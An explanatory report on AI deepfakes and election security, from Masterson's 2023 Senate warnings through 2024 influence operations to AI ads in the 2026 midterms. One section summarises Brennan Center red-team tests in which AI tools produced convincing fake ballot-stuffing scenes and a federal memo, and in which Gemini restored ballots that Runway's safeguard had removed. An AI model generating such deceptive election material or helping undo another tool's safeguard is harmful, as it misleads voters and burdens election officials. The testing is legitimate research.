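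By the second day, many participants were asking callers for credentials and checking instructions in group chats with the state office and police. The organisers did not publish how many people fell for each fake, and people in a two-day exercise have more reason to be suspicious than a clerk on an ordinary workday. Few states had anything comparable. When CNN asked all 50 about their plans for deepfakes in early 2024, 33 replied, and fewer than half of those named a specific training, policy or programme.

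The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, ran five more exercises between April and July 2024, in Georgia, Pennsylvania, Michigan, North Carolina and Ohio. Jackson, Weil and Adler (2024) report in *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* that the election officials quickly set aside deepfakes of candidates, the danger Masterson put first. They did not think it was their job to rule on campaign messages, and doing so would have looked partisan.

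Participants also thought it unlikely that a fake call from a secretary of state could change how they counted ballots. They said that major changes do not arrive by phone and that they would check with colleagues in other counties first. They considered it more plausible that someone would impersonate a local official in a call to temporary poll workers. Their confidence deserves some caution because they were discussing a hypothetical call, whereas the officials in Arizona received fake calls and many began asking for credentials only on the second day.

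Participants expected a flood of AI-generated complaints that would take up staff time. They also worried about rumours that hackers had broken into a voting-equipment supplier, since no official can prove with certainty that a break-in never happened. Many of the most alarming scenarios hardly needed AI. In one, ballots dusted with baking soda and left in a drop box could halt counting until somebody tested the powder. No scenario included an error or technical failure severe enough to make the result unknowable. But when participants imagined rioters breaking into a counting centre, they had to discuss unrecoverable ballots and a possible new vote for the people who had cast them.

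Jackson and colleagues suggest that marking official government messages could take priority over marking AI-generated content. Masterson's remedy suits election offices better than candidates, because a voter who gets a message about polling hours mainly needs to know whether the county sent it. In 2024, only 31 percent of election office websites used the simplest mark of an official source, a .gov address, which outsiders cannot buy.

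### Federal help by the 2026 midterms

Two years after CISA sent staff to the Arizona exercise, it offered much less help. The Trump administration had cut about 1,000 of its employees and $10 million from two cybersecurity programmes, one of them for state and local election officials, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026). Several secretaries of state said the agency no longer offered them live tabletop exercises or penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Minnesota expected to pay private companies about $250,000 for such tests.

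On 24 September 2026, CISA released a 13-page election security plan, more than a month later than the Homeland Security secretary had promised. It listed services for election offices but no specific threats from Russia, Iran or China that year. The critics ABC News quoted by name were Democrats. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, said CISA had continued to review his state's public websites for free, though he had hired one of its departing advisers.

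In mid-October, the agency and the FBI still issued a public warning to election officials and voters about possible AI-powered cyberattacks, as reported in EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). But two days before the vote, CNN reported that the channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts to influence voters, but the cuts had made it harder to pass on what they learned. Masterson had told the Senate in 2021 that weak channels left some states waiting years after the 2016 election for a full account of the intrusions into their own systems.

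## Whether the danger was overstated compared with older tactics

People who say that AI threatens elections may be making any of four claims:

- **Use:** campaigns, pranksters or foreign states will use generative AI.
- **Cost:** it will make deception cheaper and easier.
- **Deception:** it will fool large numbers of people.
- **Consequence:** it will change who wins, or how far people trust the result.

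A state can generate a thousand fake videos that nobody watches. Even a fake that millions believe may change no votes, if it reaches only people who have already made up their minds.

### What Masterson committed himself to

In his 2023 Senate statement, Masterson asserted only the claim about cost outright.

| Claim | His wording in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Use | Adversaries "may use this new technology to attack candidates" |
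| Cost | Stated as fact: the tools are "widely accessible" and need no special training |
| Deception | Generative AI makes content that "can mislead voters" |
| Consequence | It "could" aid operations that create doubt and distrust; he makes no claim about results |

Masterson uses much stronger language in one sentence, writing that the country faces "unprecedented threats" from states, cybercriminals and others. But he doesn't bring up AI until the next sentence, where he says it could amplify those threats, and he later calls deceptive editing "not a new threat entirely".

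Masterson warned about what could happen, so an election without mass deception by deepfake does not refute him, though it can count against the warning, depending on how likely people thought the danger was. Suppose one reader of the statement put the chance of such deception in 2024 at 60 percent and another put it at 10 percent. A year without it had a 40 percent chance of happening under the first estimate and a 90 percent chance under the second, so it favours the lower estimate by a little over two to one. Masterson gave no number, so neither estimate can be attributed to him. His priorities are easier to check, because he put fakes of a candidate's likeness "high on the list" of what adversaries might try.

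### Three other forecasts from 2023

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, went further. "I expect a tsunami of misinformation," he told the Associated Press that December, in a report that Fortune carried. He added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. Saying "expect" rather than "could" made this a forecast, but it was a forecast of the volume of misinformation, which is part of the claim about use. He too said that people "could" see particular fakes, such as President Biden being rushed to hospital or bombings that never happened.

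The Senate had heard the sceptical case six weeks before Masterson's statement, when Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer at the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, testified to the Rules Committee. In *AI and the Future of our Elections*, Cohn (2023) argued that AI "has not created a new problem" and gave three examples of deceptive editing without AI. Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign cut a passage from a speech by President Obama so that he seemed to belittle business owners. In 2020 Congressman Steve Scalise's office added the words "for police" to an activist's question to Biden. Biden's campaign that year removed more than a dozen sentences from a Trump speech, which made Trump appear to call COVID-19 a hoax.

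Cohn did not deny that AI makes such things easier, but he disputed that voters would therefore be deceived. Deepfakes had played no meaningful part in 2020 despite similar warnings, he said, and polarised voters tend to distrust material that makes their own candidate look bad. He concluded that the risk of influence was probably "at least somewhat overstated". Cohn was arguing against Klobuchar's bill on deceptive AI content, and he had a legal reason to demand evidence, because courts usually require the government to show that a restriction on political speech addresses an actual problem. A lack of evidence can defeat a bill in court without showing that the danger is small. The 2020 election was also a weak guide to later ones, since Cohn accepted that the tools had become more accessible since then.

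Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, who submitted a statement to the same forum as Masterson, took a third position. In Norden (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, he wrote that the threats might not be new, "but they will become even more dangerous". His "will" is a stronger claim than Masterson's "could". He also covered more ground, including the liar's dividend and the possibility that activists could use AI to file baseless challenges to voters' registrations in bulk. Masterson treated campaigns, political action committees (PACs, which raise and spend money on elections) and advertisers only as targets, but Norden also raised the deceptive use of AI by "campaigns, PACs, and paid advertisers". He wanted Congress to make them label misleading AI images, video and audio.

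### What Microsoft's analysts saw in 2024

Five months after the forum, Masterson's colleagues at MTAC had evidence of how Russia, Iran and China were using generative AI. In Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), dated 17 April, they wrote that the idea of polished deepfake videos deceiving the masses "has not borne out". AI content from these states had rarely spread widely and had fooled audiences in only a few cases. Fake news stories carrying a real outlet's stolen logo got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video MTAC had assessed. MTAC predicted that the simplest manipulations would have the most impact in the American election.

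MTAC still considered some uses of AI effective. Real footage with a small AI addition, such as a cloned voice, worked better than fully AI-generated video. Audio was more convincing than video, partly because listeners have fewer visual oddities to notice. Fakes also worked better during a crisis or when they showed unfamiliar people. MTAC added that any sophisticated deepfake that appeared in November would probably be made with a tool not yet on the market.

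By August the forecast looked sound. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) reported that nearly all the state groups had tried AI, but many had "pivoted back" to simple edits, misdescribed material and false stories carrying trusted logos. Some uses of AI were more mundane than the warnings had suggested. Operators of four Iranian websites that posed as American news outlets had probably used it to reword stolen articles and write headlines. A Russian group called Rybar made a 30-second AI video of immigrant zombies massing at the southern border, which was clearly not real footage.

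Clint Watts, who ran MTAC, said at a summit that September that his team had logged hundreds of instances of AI use by these states in 14 months. He said people in crowds had been "remarkably brilliant" at spotting deepfakes but tended to be duped when they met one alone, The Washington Times reported. On a public post, one viewer who recognises the original footage can warn the rest, but people who get a phone call, like the New Hampshire voters who answered the Biden robocall, have no such help.

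The videos that Russia aimed at Kamala Harris fit this pattern. Russian groups struggled at first to adapt after Biden left the race, but by late August two of them were using videos to discredit her, according to Microsoft's *Russian election interference efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign* (2024). One group, which Microsoft calls Storm-1516, staged a video of supposed Harris supporters beating up a Trump supporter. It got at least five million impressions, according to Smith's *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries* (2024). Another staged video falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run and reportedly drew more than two million views in a week. The Record reported that it spread through a fictitious San Francisco news outlet that the video's makers had set up days earlier.

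Smith told senators that Microsoft had so far seen no "impactful use of AI" in the American campaign, so the company evidently did not attribute those millions of views to AI. But Microsoft wrote in its September assessment that it expected Russian groups to spread "even AI-enhanced propaganda" before the vote. A separate Russian group had posted two deceptively edited videos of Harris. In Masterson's terms, adversaries did go after a candidate's reputation, but the videos known to have reached large audiences relied on staging rather than a synthetic likeness.

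MTAC could log only the fakes it recognised, so its findings would not include a deepfake good enough to escape notice. Impressions measure how often a platform displayed a video, not how many people believed it. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in a reassuring result, but researchers outside the company reached a similar view. In *Apocalypse later?*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Jackson and Conroy (2024) found that people had treated most deepfakes more like memes than evidence. They drew on interviews, a survey and an expert forum.

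They reasoned that making propaganda had never been the hardest part, because voters' attention is limited and a message still has to reach them. Campaign text messages seemed to work in 2020, but by 2024 there were so many that people treated them as spam. Most people hang up on robocalls. A crude edit that made Nancy Pelosi appear drunk spread widely without generative AI, perhaps because it suited what her opponents already believed. If distribution and belief are what limit propaganda, a tenfold fall in the cost of a fake may increase deception only slightly.

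Some of the experts replied that a small rise could still matter. A stadium's worth of voters might decide an American presidential election, and in an emergency, rumours can spread before reporters check them. Jackson and Conroy thought the larger danger was a slow loss of trust, "more akin to a cancer than a heart attack". Trump tried something close to the liar's dividend in August 2024, when he claimed that Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at an airport rally, although thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had photographed it.

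### Why nobody knows what the Slovak recording did

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording made with AI appeared on Telegram. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. In another AI fake, he seemed to talk about raising the price of beer. The vote-rigging clip quickly spread to TikTok, YouTube and Facebook, and a former Slovak official estimated that hundreds of thousands of people saw posts containing it, according to Devine, O'Sullivan and Lyngaas in *A fake recording of a candidate saying he'd rigged the election*. Šimečka's party lost to one friendlier to Russia.

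This is as good a candidate as any for a deepfake that changed a result, and Norden told the Senate forum that it had "possibly" skewed the election. Šimečka himself said it "probably had some effect" but that there was no way to know whether it altered the outcome. To estimate the number of votes he lost, a researcher would need to multiply three quantities:

1. the number of eligible voters who heard the recording;
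2. the share of them who would otherwise have voted for his party;
3. the share of those supporters who changed their vote, or stayed at home, because of it.

Only the first has been estimated, and only roughly. If 300,000 people heard the recording and a fifth of them had planned to vote for Šimečka, it reached 60,000 of his voters. He would have lost 60 votes if one in a thousand of them changed their minds, and 6,000 if one in ten did. The one in a thousand and one in ten are both made-up figures, and nothing known about the recording rules out either.

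An opinion poll could not establish whether the clip, whose maker nobody has confirmed, affected the vote. Two days left little time to poll voters before and after it surfaced, and a shift of a few thousand votes would fall within the margin of error. Comparing people who heard the clip with people who didn't would also mislead. Šimečka said it played to conspiracy theories that part of the population already believed, and those people may have been more likely to hear it and less likely to vote for him in the first place. About an hour before the clip surfaced, Russia's foreign intelligence service also accused the United States of meddling on his party's behalf, so even a measurable loss of votes would have had more than one possible cause.

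Paul Vallas, who lost a close race for mayor of Chicago in 2023, was the target of a fake clip in which he seemed to condone police killings. It got thousands of views before it was deleted. Devine and colleagues reported that Vallas did not think the clip had cost him the race, but thought it was "a factor". The same uncertainty weakens confident claims that deepfakes did not influence voters in 2024. Nobody ran an experiment that could show they changed no votes, so the year's evidence is much better on how deepfakes were used and how far they spread than on what effect they had.

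### What Masterson taught officials in August 2025

The main presentation in the slides that Masterson and Chumley prepared for secretaries of state is about AI as an office tool. It lists ten uses:

- processing paperwork;
- creating images and icons;
- translation;
- internal operations and staff training;
- supporting audits and analysing cast vote records, the electronic records of how each ballot was marked;
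- planning scenarios and tabletop exercises;
- summarising documents and legislation;
- communicating with the public;
- removing personal information from documents;
- automating repetitive tasks.

The next slide rules out AI for casting votes, for primary counting and tallying, for high-risk situations, and for situations where a person would have difficulty checking the output or stepping in. A former certifier of voting systems would naturally draw the line there, since a mistranslated leaflet is easier to correct than a wrong count.

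Much of the rest is practical advice for officials to start with reputable tools and low-stakes tasks, learn the tools' legal and technical limits, and write a policy on AI use. A chart rates the privacy of products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, but it is labeled an informal assessment from July 2024, so it was a year old. Microsoft was also running workshops for election bodies around the world, with sample code and a library of prompts. In one demonstration, AI checks ballot proofs before printing for more than a dozen common errors, such as misspellings and missing candidates. In another, it makes a first attempt at redacting addresses and Social Security numbers from records due for release.

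Deepfakes appear only in the annex, on a slide about lessons from 2024. According to the slide, bad actors "didn't need shiny, high quality AI content to be effective." The hardest images to detect looked unprofessional and lacked the usual gloss of AI pictures. Some operators used AI partly to copy real news sites. Others used it for trivial details, such as a logo at the start of a video, so finding AI in a file did not prove that its message was false. The slide's other lesson is that interpreting the results of detection software requires experienced analysts. The remaining annex slides cover how to write a good prompt and include reminders that AI is "not a silver bullet" and that officials must always proofread its output.

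The 2024 slide differs in emphasis from the Senate statement, which had warned of "realistic and deceptive content". The slide is compatible with MTAC's findings, but it could mean either that rough AI content was enough or that operators hardly needed AI at all, and it includes no measure of "effective". The placement of deepfakes in an annex is weaker evidence of what Masterson thought, because the session was meant to teach officials to use AI and Microsoft sells one of the products in the chart.

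### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The claim about use, at least, looked very different by the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in that cycle, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, according to a short item by Deck (2026) citing the journalism institute Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads. The multiple is so large because spending in 2024 was tiny. It implies a total of less than about $62,000, so paid AI advertising barely existed when Microsoft's analysts were writing their reassuring reports.

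The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI ads by May. By 4 September it had found at least 164, with spending just under $80 million, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The tally reached 220 by mid-October, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

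The group finds these ads through news reports, its own monitoring and searches for AI disclaimers, and it says its total is an undercount. The method probably also overstates how often the ads are labelled, because searching for disclaimers easily finds labelled ads but may miss unlabelled ones that look real. The true share without a label could therefore be higher than 70 percent.

The spending totals do not measure deception, however. They include any ad generated or enhanced with AI, and some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage. But by June, attack ads were showing candidates in compromising situations that never occurred, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), and some campaigns disclosed this voluntarily. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed differing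 state rules for the many unlabeled ads.

Cohn's point about continuity still applies. The Texas Tribune (2026), reporting on the state's primaries, described AI as a faster and more accessible tool alongside cheap fakes and pictures taken out of context. Heavy spending also does not prove that the ads worked. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cited growing evidence that they may backfire, and noted that Andrew Cuomo drew wide criticism for AI ads about his opponent Zohran Mamdani in New York's 2025 mayoral race.

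### Chatbots that reject a lie and illustrate it

The Brennan Center tested AI tools between February and August 2026, and again in October. The researchers first gave six chatbots false claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. However, they made smaller mistakes. Claude, for example, rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig a result, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

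Every picture, audio and video tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and one of a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to identify the fakes, even those they had made themselves. They still failed after a California law required companies to attach provenance data to generated images and offer free detection tools.

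Safeguards did not improve steadily either. In October, ChatGPT answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, but Gemini no longer added a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. Switching products also made one safeguard easy to undo. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in a tampering scene with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back on request.

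Three years later, these tests strongly support Masterson's claim about cost. They also bear on MTAC's reassurance, since a group that hired actors in 2024 could now generate a similar scene from a one-sentence prompt. But the researchers measured what the tools would make, not how many voters saw or believed such images. Foreign states were still interested. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in outlets around the world.

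### The actor that Masterson left out

Domestic campaigns were the most visible users of political AI in 2026, and Masterson's statement underrated the threat they posed. He presented campaigns only as victims, although Microsoft had endorsed Klobuchar's bill on deceptive political ads the day before and so knew that the danger could come from a campaign.

The criticism does not apply to everyone who spoke in 2023. Norden named campaigns and paid advertisers, and all three of Cohn's examples came from American politicians. Comparison by volume also understates foreign states' activity, because campaigns pay openly for their ads while influence operations try to leave no record. By August 2026 Norden was more worried about another domestic source, one that did not need AI to reach the public. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*,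 that the president and his administration were repeating falsehoods about elections, and that many local officials no longer trusted the federal government enough to accept its help.

Masterson's preferred remedy works poorly against a campaign that fakes its opponent in an attack ad, because the campaign could sign the ad with valid Content Credentials. If the credentials recorded the use of AI, a viewer who checked them would learn of it, but a voter watching television would not. The mandatory labels that Norden proposed would reach that voter. The opponent could also seek recourse, as Masterson proposed.
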